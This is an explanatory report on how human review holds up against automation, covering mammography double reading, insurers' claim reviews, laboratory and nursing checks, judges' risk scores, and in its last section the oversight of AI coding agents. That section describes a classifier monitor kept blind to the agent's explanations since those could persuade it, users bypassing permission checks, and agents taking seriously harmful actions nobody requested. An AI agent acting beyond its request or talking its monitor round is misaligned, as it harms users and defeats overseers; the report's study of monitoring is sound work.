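Growing demand can use up savings in reading time too. In 2024–25, complex scans increased by 9% and the workforce by 4.3%, so complex scans per radiologist rose by about 4.5%. At that rate, a department that freed 4.5% of its radiologists' time, as Norway's breast centres might, would lose the whole gain in a year. The comparison is loose because complex scans and screening mammograms are different work, but a department could adopt AI, keep all its staff and still have no more time for independent judgments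 than before.

The remaining work may also become harder. Departments tend to outsource simpler scans, and the college suspects this leaves their own radiologists with a more tiring mix of cases. AI triage could have the same effect if it removed the easy mammograms. The Norwegian researchers say low-risk mammograms are probably quicker to read than average, so sending them to a single reader would cut reading time by a smaller share than it cuts the number of readings.

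None of these figures show managers raising quotas or cutting posts because of AI. With so many recruitment freezes, job cuts due to AI would be hard to detect, since a post that AI made unnecessary would look the same as one the hospital couldn't afford to fill.

AI-drafted reports seem to be the most promising way to save time without dropping a reading. Of the departments using them, 24% reported less work and none reported more. But few departments use them, so that 24% is only about 1 in 40 of all departments, and the figure is based on directors' opinions about workload rather than measured reporting times.

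How drafting software affects a radiologist's independence depends on what it drafts from. If it writes up findings that the radiologist has dictated, the radiologist has already made a judgment. If it drafts the report from the image, the radiologist starts with the AI's opinion, as in concurrent reading. A department could describe both uses as help with paperwork.

### Do faster or tired readers miss more?

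If the time saved leads to higher quotas, the quality of the remaining human reading depends on how well people cope with speed and fatigue. Evidence from general radiology gives some reason for concern. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of trainees who worked more than ten hours in a row. Major errors, meaning ones that could affect a patient, appeared in 2% of their reports from the last two hours of a shift and 1% of earlier ones. A much larger study of 2.9 million examinations found more major errors when radiologists worked longer shifts and when they had more scans to read. Both studies were observational, so difficult cases or understaffed shifts may explain part of the pattern.

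Fatigue could be a particular problem for double reading, because in England both readers usually read a batch of mammograms in the same order. If attention fades towards the end of a batch, both will be least attentive when reading the same women's mammograms, even if neither can see the other's opinion.

Performance declines during long, repetitive searches, an effect known as the "vigilance decrement". Wartime studies had found that radar operators detected fewer targets after 30 to 45 minutes. The CO-OPS trial tested a simple remedy, having the second reader go through the batch backwards. Its protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, explains that with the order reversed, the two readers would perform best on different women.

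The trial included more than a million women at 46 English centres, and Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016) found no significant difference in cancer detection. According to the abstract reproduced by cancer.fr, the detection rates differed by 0.01 percentage points (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). The two readers disagreed on 3.43% of cases in one group and 3.48% in the other. Reversing the order costs almost nothing, but it could make readers' errors more different only if readers got worse during a batch, and they apparently did not.

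Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's data to examine longer sessions. They followed 360 readers through as many as 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more:

| Position since the last break | Average reading time | Women the reader wanted to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.7 seconds | 4.66% |
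| 100th mammogram | 60.6 seconds | 3.69% |
| 200th mammogram | 55.1 seconds | 3.24% |

Readers became about 25% faster, yet the share of cancers they found did not change measurably. They raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy improved. The pattern was the same whichever end of the batch they started from, so easier mammograms later in the batch are unlikely to explain it. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier analysis of one English centre, also found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break.

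Norwegian data are less reassuring. In a study of 148 radiologists that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, false alarms also fell over the first 100 mammograms, but correct recalls fell too, by about 5%, or roughly one fewer cancer found for every 5,000 mammograms. In the researchers' model, faster reading accounted for about 17% of the fall.

The difference may depend on how much time readers had to begin with. The English readers took a median of 36 seconds per mammogram, while Norway's software recorded 25 seconds in 2024. People who already read quickly may have less time to lose before they start missing cancers. But the two programmes also screen different groups of women at different intervals.

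Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers change their standards during a session instead of becoming less able to see cancer. They search for less time before moving on, and they need stronger signs before recalling a woman. Other researchers developed this explanation to describe searches for rare targets, so it could also apply to AI triage, which tells a reader that cancer is especially unlikely in a group of mammograms. That reader might search more briefly even when well rested.

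The English results also come from people who chose when to take breaks and how long to spend on each case. In a small study of airport baggage screeners, performance held up fairly well at low and medium workloads but declined over time at high ones. The English data therefore do not establish that radiologists would find as many cancers if a quota forced them to work 25% faster.

NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* limits the trial's conclusions to programmes with two readers. A programme that replaced one reader with AI would need new evidence, because it would no longer have a second person to compensate for a lapse.

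Time pressure can occasionally help keep a second reader's judgment independent. In England, even blinded second readers could find the first reader's opinion in the woman's paper notes, but Cooper and colleagues expect that they rarely looked, because they had too many mammograms to read. The same pressure would make readers more likely to use an AI score displayed on the screen, since looking at it takes no effort.

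### AI use and burnout

Workload may also affect whether people are willing to keep making independent judgments. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed radiologists across China and found that those who used AI were more likely to be burned out. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, gives the rates as 40.9% among AI users and 38.6% among non-users, in a sample of 6,726. Burnout was also more common among those who used AI more.

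The gap is small, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot show that AI caused it. Busy hospitals may be more likely to buy AI, and their radiologists would probably be more burned out anyway. According to the review, there have been very few randomised trials of AI in this field.

The association was stronger among radiologists with heavy workloads or a low opinion of AI. A second-reader design could easily affect both groups, because they must do all of their usual work and then deal with the AI's disagreements. The veterinary radiologists who judged first also rated their AI as less useful than their colleagues did. Users who find a procedure tiring and see little benefit may follow it carelessly long before anyone formally abolishes it.

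### Do people keep the skill to judge without AI?

Even a rested reader with plenty of time needs practice. The most worrying evidence that AI can weaken unaided judgment comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible polyps on the live video as the doctor searches.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. According to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these unaided examinations beforehand (confidence interval 25.3% to 31.6%) and 22.1% afterwards (19.0% to 25.3%), a relative fall of 22%.

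A loss of that size would reduce the benefit of independent reading. In the worked example, the human reader found 9 of the 12 cancers that the AI missed. A reader whose detection rate fell by 22% would find 7.

The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods, such as differences in the patients, may have contributed. It also cannot separate lost skill from reduced effort. Doctors who had become used to the AI's marks may have searched less actively on the days without them. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, mention an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using such a system. If the cause was a habit of searching less actively, it might disappear more quickly than a true loss of skill.

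Pedersen and colleagues' own trial tested what happens after the AI is gone. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
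| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their rate after losing it was still higher than before they got it, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the examinations.

This is some evidence against lasting harm, but it does not refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once AI is removed. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Their confidence interval is consistent with a fall of nearly a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. Some of the inexperienced doctors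 did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

Other studies also suggest that decline is not inevitable. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not fall after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. However, three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six people.

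Most hospitals are unlikely to remove AI after adopting it, so their situation will be closer to the Polish one than the Norwegian one. The Polish result also suggests that occasional unaided work may not be enough to preserve performance, since the doctors there were still doing some. A second-reader design should give people more practice because it requires an unaided judgment on every case. None of these studies tested that design, because colonoscopy AI shows its marks during the search.

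Reader replacement creates a different practice problem because each radiologist reads fewer mammograms. Norway's 95 screening radiologists averaged about 5,200 readings each in 2024. With AI as one of the two readers, the average would fall to about 2,600. England requires its readers to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. A programme could keep its readers in practice by giving the work to half as many people, but it would then have fewer trained readers if the AI failed or if it wanted to restore double reading.

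Trainees also need suitable cases to learn from. In the UK census, 55% of clinical directors worried that outsourcing reduces training opportunities, possibly because it takes away the simpler scans that trainees can report. AI that handled the easiest cases alone could also reduce these opportunities. The effect on independent judgment might appear only years later, when those trainees become the senior readers who settle disagreements with the AI.

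### What clinicians want and what departments do

Radiologists' comments in the UK census suggest that many would prefer help with other tasks to a second opinion on images. One wanted AI for administration because the hospital had no administrative staff on site. Another said AI helped somewhat with stroke scans but slowed reporting, because it was often wrong and the radiologist then had to explain the disagreement in the report. A third thought AI probably helped with prostate scans but had taken a long time to introduce.

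These are individual comments, but the college draws a similar conclusion from its survey and wants the government to invest in AI for administrative work. Among directors who had tried a better mix of staff or more administrative support, 70% said it had made their departments more productive, compared with only 28% of those who had introduced AI.

An administrative tool could support independent judgment by giving radiologists more time to look at images, but only if the hospital let them use the time that way. The radiologist's complaint about stroke scans also shows why time pressure can discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Agreeing requires no explanation, so a busy radiologist has a reason to let a doubtful finding stand.

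Clinicians' preferences may have little influence on what their hospitals buy. In the census, 86% of clinical directors had concerns about the quality of outsourced reports, and 90% about the extra work they create, such as double-checking. Yet spending on outsourcing and other extra reporting capacity has more than doubled since 2021, because departments cannot read all the scans themselves. NHS radiologists probably write some of the outsourced reports, since about three in ten consultants also work part-time for remote reporting companies. Departments that rely on outsourced reports despite their concerns could come to rely on AI in the same way, even if their radiologists would rather read the images first.

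## Human review under cost pressure in insurance, laboratories and courts

A health insurer can gain from a reviewer who works too fast, whereas a breast screening programme has little to gain because its purpose is to find cancer. In many American states, a doctor has to review a claim before the insurer may refuse it on medical grounds. The insurer employs that doctor, sets the pace of work and keeps the money when the doctor refuses the claim.

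### Cigna: denials signed in batches

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records of how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, handled certain refusals. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, or roughly 3,000 every working day.

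The system, called PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is more than a decade old and much simpler than current AI. Cigna listed which tests and treatments it would pay for with each illness. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

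To save money, Cigna introduced quick reviews for claims it had been paying without review, rather than gradually cutting back careful ones. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a medical director reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay cheap claims. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would produce over 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than a full review would have cost. The requirement for a doctor's review had in effect protected small claims until a signature was enough to meet it.

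Cigna also measured speed, sending medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PXDX cases they had cleared. It had little reason to expect many challenges to its mistakes, since one company document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

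Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings with correct diagnosis codes. It also said that PXDX denies nobody care, because the reviews happen after treatment. In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a spokesperson also rejected the description of the process. The company did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, defended it by saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. If the list were always right, a doctor would add nothing by opening the file. Van Terheyden's test had confirmed a deficiency, the sort of fact a doctor can find in a file but not in a list of codes.

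Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In their summary in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse its doctors of using the algorithm to deny thousands of claims without meaningful medical review. The judge has since narrowed the case, accepting that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

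The next major question is whether the remaining plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) set deadlines of 15 October 2026 for their request and 23 December for Cigna's opposition. In August, both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Even under the *Scheduling Order*, written arguments would have continued into February 2027.

### UnitedHealth: does a forecast make the decision?

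The case against UnitedHealth is harder to judge, because the company says that a doctor does decide. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. The tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, usually after leaving hospital. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the companies improperly handed their review of claims to the tool.

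UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two levels of human review. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) follow patients and can approve further care. If a coordinator is unsure whether a stay is still necessary, one of about 122 medical directors examines the case. Only these doctors can deny coverage, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict.

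This arrangement is sensible in principle, because denying coverage takes more work than approving it. But the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. The forecast can therefore influence which patients face a possible denial, and when, even if no doctor sees the forecast. AI triage in mammography has a similar effect.

Staff targets could give the forecast more influence than the formal rules do. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and says staff who missed it risked discipline (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter, 2026). A coordinator in that position could approve a longer stay but would have a personal reason not to.

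The best-known number in the case, nH Predict's "90% error rate", is weaker evidence. As Potter explains, the complaint alleges that about 90% of denials were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that would mean two appeals and about two reversals, with no information about the other 998. People are also more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of the time, so a high reversal rate is not unique to this tool.

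A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites this as a reason to let the plaintiffs see older documents. The rise is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but nH Predict's forecast was only one part of the system for managing care that naviHealth brought.

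In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. For the remaining claims, the court has to determine whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made decisions, as UnitedHealth's insurance documents said they would.

In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, what savings it expected, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff. The court did not require the source code, and it postponed the question of whether the tool decides coverage. The company has separately agreed to provide data on how many notices ending coverage it issued. Dividing the medical directors' working hours by the number of denials they made would give the maximum average time they could have spent on each. The equivalent figure was the most revealing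 one for Cigna, but nobody has published it for UnitedHealth.

The case is unlikely to end soon. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent the whole class and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. On 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence, moved a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other new dates (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

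### How much a case report can prove

Cigna is only one case, but its records are detailed enough to be good evidence that a large organisation can meet a requirement for human review on paper while its reviewers do almost no reviewing. The records can also show how this happened, through batch signatures, speed scorecards and the expectation that few people would appeal.

A few such cases don't show how common nominal review is, because reporters and lawyers look for failures. The cases also don't show what would have happened without the software. Cigna would probably have paid most of the claims, but another insurer might have found a different cheap way to deny them. Allegations in a lawsuit are even weaker evidence until a court has tested them, and no court has tested the central allegation against UnitedHealth.

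### Cervical smears: limits that an inspector can count

American laboratories went through a scandal in the 1980s over review that was done in name only, before computers could do any of the work. In a cervical smear test, a technician searches a slide of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or changes that may lead to it. Most smears, like most mammograms, are normal, so a technician who barely looks will usually be right.

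In 1987, Walt Bogdanich of the Wall Street Journal reported that some laboratories were paying technicians by the slide to read Pap smears and letting them read far more than professional guidelines advised. Some technicians took slides home or worked for several laboratories. Some women whose smears the laboratories had reported as normal later developed cancer. The laboratories competed on price, and the doctors who sent them smears could not tell how carefully the technicians had read them.

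Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The regulations that followed limited each technician to 100 slides in any 24 hours, read over at least eight hours, which works out at 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit covers a technician's combined work at all laboratories. Supervisors have to set a lower limit for technicians whose results call for it, and the rules forbid laboratories from treating 100 as a target.

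The regulations also require someone qualified to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that technicians have called negative, before the laboratory reports those results. The sample must include some cases from women at higher risk. When a woman's new smear shows a serious abnormality, the laboratory must look again at her negative smears from the previous five years.

Compliance with these two rules is easier to check than compliance with a general duty to review. An inspector can count slides, hours and rechecks, but has to guess at what a doctor was thinking to tell whether the doctor "reviewed" a claim. The cap also limits what an employer can gain by rushing technicians, because a technician who finishes early cannot take on more slides that day. It cannot make technicians concentrate, since effort remains hard to observe, but it removes one of the main reasons they might not.

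The recheck provides evidence about that effort but prevents few errors directly. If a technician wrongly passes 20 abnormal smears among 5,000 negatives in a year, a random 10% recheck will include about two of them. Over time, though, it can reveal a technician who misses many more than colleagues do, and technicians never know which slides someone will re-examine. It is not a blind audit, because the second reviewer knows that the first called the slide negative.

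Nobody randomly assigned laboratories to follow these rules, so their effect on cancer is uncertain. The rules have lasted for more than three decades, longer than most of the arrangements in this field. They have probably survived partly because every competitor has to bear the same cost. A laboratory that rechecked slides voluntarily in 1987 would have had to charge more than its rivals for a benefit that customers could not see.

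Automation later loosened the cap. Newer systems scan each slide and direct the technician to the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. Federal guidance from 2010 counts a slide as half a slide if the technician looks only at those areas, so a technician can legally read up to 200 a day, at an average of 2.4 minutes each. In 2013, the American Society of Cytopathology recommended an average of fewer than 70 slides a day for this kind of screening. As with the threshold for single reading in Denmark, the rule stayed in place while the definition of a unit changed.

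### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the dose, or reads the prescription and label, without hearing the first nurse's answer.

Trials give this some support. In a study published in 1992, Kruse and colleagues compared using one nurse with using two in an Australian hospital for older patients. Errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 medicines given with one nurse to 2.12 with two, or about one fewer error for every 1,160 medicines. In a 2018 simulation by Douglass and colleagues, all of the nurses working in pairs noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of those checking alone. Only 33% of pairs and 9% of nurses checking alone noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. These estimates are imprecise because the simulation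 included only 43 pairs.

Ordinary practice looks very different. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) sent observers to an Australian children's hospital, where they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these:

| What happened when policy required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Second nurse checked after the first had shared information | 3,296 | 92.5% |
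| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Two nurses almost always took part in the check, as required, but they almost never made their judgments separately. The hospital still paid for the time this took, which averaged 6.4 minutes per double-check, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Errors were not clearly less common than when one nurse checked alone.

Cost-cutting by managers cannot explain this, because the second nurse was there. Talking is the easiest way for two busy nurses to complete a check, and the signature looks the same whether the second nurse calculated the dose or only agreed with it. When policy left the choice to them, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses, and those doses had fewer errors. They may have paid more attention to checks they considered worthwhile, though the doses they chose may also have differed in other ways.

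A hospital could protect independence by having the second nurse enter a calculated dose before the screen displays the first nurse's figure.

### Judges who don't defer to risk scores

Evidence from American courts is the main reason to doubt what the insurance and nursing cases suggest, that any human reviewer will end up agreeing with whatever judgment comes first. Judges there often receive a computed score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. They see it before deciding whom to release, so the design does nothing to protect their independence.

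Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on how judges respond to algorithmic scores. They find no sign of over-reliance and describe the scores' effect on decisions as modest at most. In laboratory experiments, people shown algorithmic advice about a defendant changed their prediction in only 7% of cases.

The best evidence is a field trial of 1,891 cases in which judges received the score for some defendants and not for others. Judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time, but this overstates their deference because they would have made many of the same decisions without it. Receiving the score did not significantly change how often they made errors about who would reoffend.

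Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia bears most directly on whether people naturally drift into accepting automated advice. The state introduced a risk score in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The score's influence on judges fell over time, whereas drift should have increased it.

This is a serious objection to treating drift as inevitable, although the evidence for a decline comes from one study in one state. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically, and they call for more studies that follow judges over time. Most of the tools they cover are fairly simple statistical formulas. Pretrial tools usually score between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Judges have less reason to rely on such a tool than radiologists do on a good mammography AI.

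The feedback judges get may also make them distrust the scores. A judge who releases someone because of a low score may find out if that person commits a crime, but nobody can tell the judge which of the people in jail would have caused no trouble. The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model loses trust in a good machine for a similar reason.

Courts differ from Cigna's claims department in ways that probably matter more than the psychology of the people involved. A judge has to hold a hearing whatever the score is, so deferring to it saves the court little labour. Defence lawyers and prosecutors can point out what the score omits. The judge also learns things that the tool never receives, and decides one named person's case at a time, in public. Cigna's doctors had no hearing, no opposing side and no file in front of them, and they could save a lot of time by agreeing.

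Judges who decide independently of the software can still be swayed by other influences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

Resisting good advice can also do harm. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated by simulation that releasing defendants according to a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. A study of 62 judges found that some made better decisions than an algorithm recommended, apparently because they used relevant details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse gave too much weight to details like an out-of-state address. A court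 that preserves human judgment would keep both kinds of judge, and would need to compare their decisions with later outcomes to tell which were which.

### What current rules require

Lawmakers are now writing human review into rules on AI, mostly as a general duty. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Under the article, they should also be aware of automation bias.

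The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, which includes using cameras to pick out a face from a database. No one may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the closest the Act comes to double reading. But both people can see the machine's match before they judge, and a system that searches a large database will tend to return people who look like the person being sought. Germany's double-reading rule has the same gap. Lawmakers can also waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, and these are among the technology's most likely uses.

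Article 14 was due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so whether operators have to comply yet depends on that amendment.

A 2016 American statute uses the word "independently" in a different sense. It exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA explains this test in guidance it revised in January 2026. The clinician must be able to check the reasoning, but may read the recommendation first and does not have to check anything. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

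Several states have responded more directly to the insurance cases. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician, not an AI tool, to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a doctor to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part.

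| Rule | What it requires of people | Must they judge before seeing the software's output? | What an inspector can easily verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Oversight, with the power to override or stop the system | No | Whether the controls and trained staff exist |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Separate confirmation by two people | No | Two recorded confirmations |
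| US exemption for clinical advice software | Clinicians must be able to review the basis for the advice | No | Whether the software shows its basis |
| California and Arizona insurance laws | A clinician makes or individually reviews each medical denial | No | Who signed |
| US cervical smear rules | At most 100 slides a day, with 10% of negatives rechecked | No | Slides, hours and rechecks |

Arizona's wording would clearly forbid signing 50 denials in 10 seconds, but a regulator would need the kind of records that ProPublica obtained from inside Cigna to enforce it. Neither Arizona nor California sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of denials per day.

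A cap like the one for smears would have required Cigna to use far more doctors. At 100 denials a day, 300,000 would have taken 3,000 working days, or about 75 doctors for two months. The denials might still have been profitable. If a doctor's time cost $200 an hour, 4.8 minutes per denial would cost $16, compared with the $135 or so that Cigna expected to save on each nerve test.

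## Human review of AI agents and AI-written code

A daily limit on cases, like the one for cervical smears, would be hard to apply to software, because a company that adopts AI has much more code to check, and the amount keeps growing. By contrast, a breast screening programme has about the same number of mammograms to read whether or not it uses AI.

### More code than people can read

Anthropic, which develops Claude, is an extreme case. The company disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. That figure measures the amount of code, which does not necessarily make a program more useful, although TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic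 com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) calls it a rise in productivity.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Other developers are also making more use of coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a programming task in many steps, editing files and running commands as they go. Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

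Software teams traditionally use code review, in which a colleague reads a programmer's proposed change, known as a pull request, before anyone merges it into the shared code. Suppose that in 2024 a colleague spent 30 minutes (an invented figure) reviewing one engineer's code from a single day. Reviewing 45 times as much code at the same speed would take 22.5 hours. Engineers who no longer write much code themselves might be able to review for four hours a day, but they would still have only about 5 minutes for an amount of code that used to get 30.

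The code could still be at least as good as before. Much of it may be tests and repetitive edits that need little reading, and AI can review code too. To find out, a company would have to track how many defects reach its users and how many of those a careful human reviewer would have caught.

Human attention per code change can fall even while every reviewer keeps their job and works as hard as before, whereas in radiology someone usually has to decide to remove a human reading.

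### From permission prompts to automatic approval

Code review happens after the work is done, but an agent can also do damage while it works, for example by deleting the wrong files or sending private data to a public site. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before every file change and command. Developers who found this tiresome could switch off all the prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

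Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to a later count in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so high approval doesn't prove that users were careless. But when Claude presented plans for whole tasks, users rejected 39% of them. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to have an opinion about. Some of those rejections probably reflected taste rather than danger, but they show that people were reading the plans.

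Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users let Claude run without manual approval more often than new users did. They also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking each action to watching for problems. New users may interrupt less partly because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting. They also start with approval prompts on and may take time to change the settings.

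Agents become harder to monitor as they work for longer. In the same study, Anthropic found that the longest stretches agents worked without stopping had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether each risky action may go ahead. The classifier is given the user's request and the action the agent is trying to take, but not the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It did worse on the engineers' test cases when they included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions.

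The classifier is therefore independent of the agent's account, like a blinded second reader. Human code reviewers usually lack this protection because a pull request normally comes with an explanation of why the change is right. They could read the change before the explanation at no extra cost, but an experiment on a classifier cannot show that doing so would help them.

### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

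Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. At some point in each session, the prompt on the screen was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases in which only one of them objected, from which the rest follows:

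| Who blocked the dangerous command | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 | 13.0% |
| Auto mode only | 800 | 76.0% |
| The tester only | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that got past auto mode were also harder for people to spot. In ScreenTrustCAD, by contrast, adding one radiologist's reading to the AI's raised the number of cancers found by 6%.

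The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Mammogram readers in England showed no such decline, but they were experts who worked at their own pace and had to judge each image. The prompts, by contrast, interrupted testers who were trying to finish something else.

These results probably understate what a careful developer can do, because the testers worked in an artificial environment on code that was not theirs and faced no consequences if it broke. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But the gap is so large that a more realistic test would probably not reverse it for people who approve prompts by habit.

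The company's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The comparison also omits how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

The planted commands measured whether people were paying attention, which reading times and approval rates cannot measure. Any company could check its own reviewers this way, as long as the planted change could not run. The tests would take few staff hours, and reviewers who knew they happened would have some reason to keep paying attention.

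### Why the default changed

Between 24 March and 14 August 2026, auto mode went from a preview to the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. That took less than five months, while computer-aided detection took about 18 years to go from a second look to concurrent reading. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

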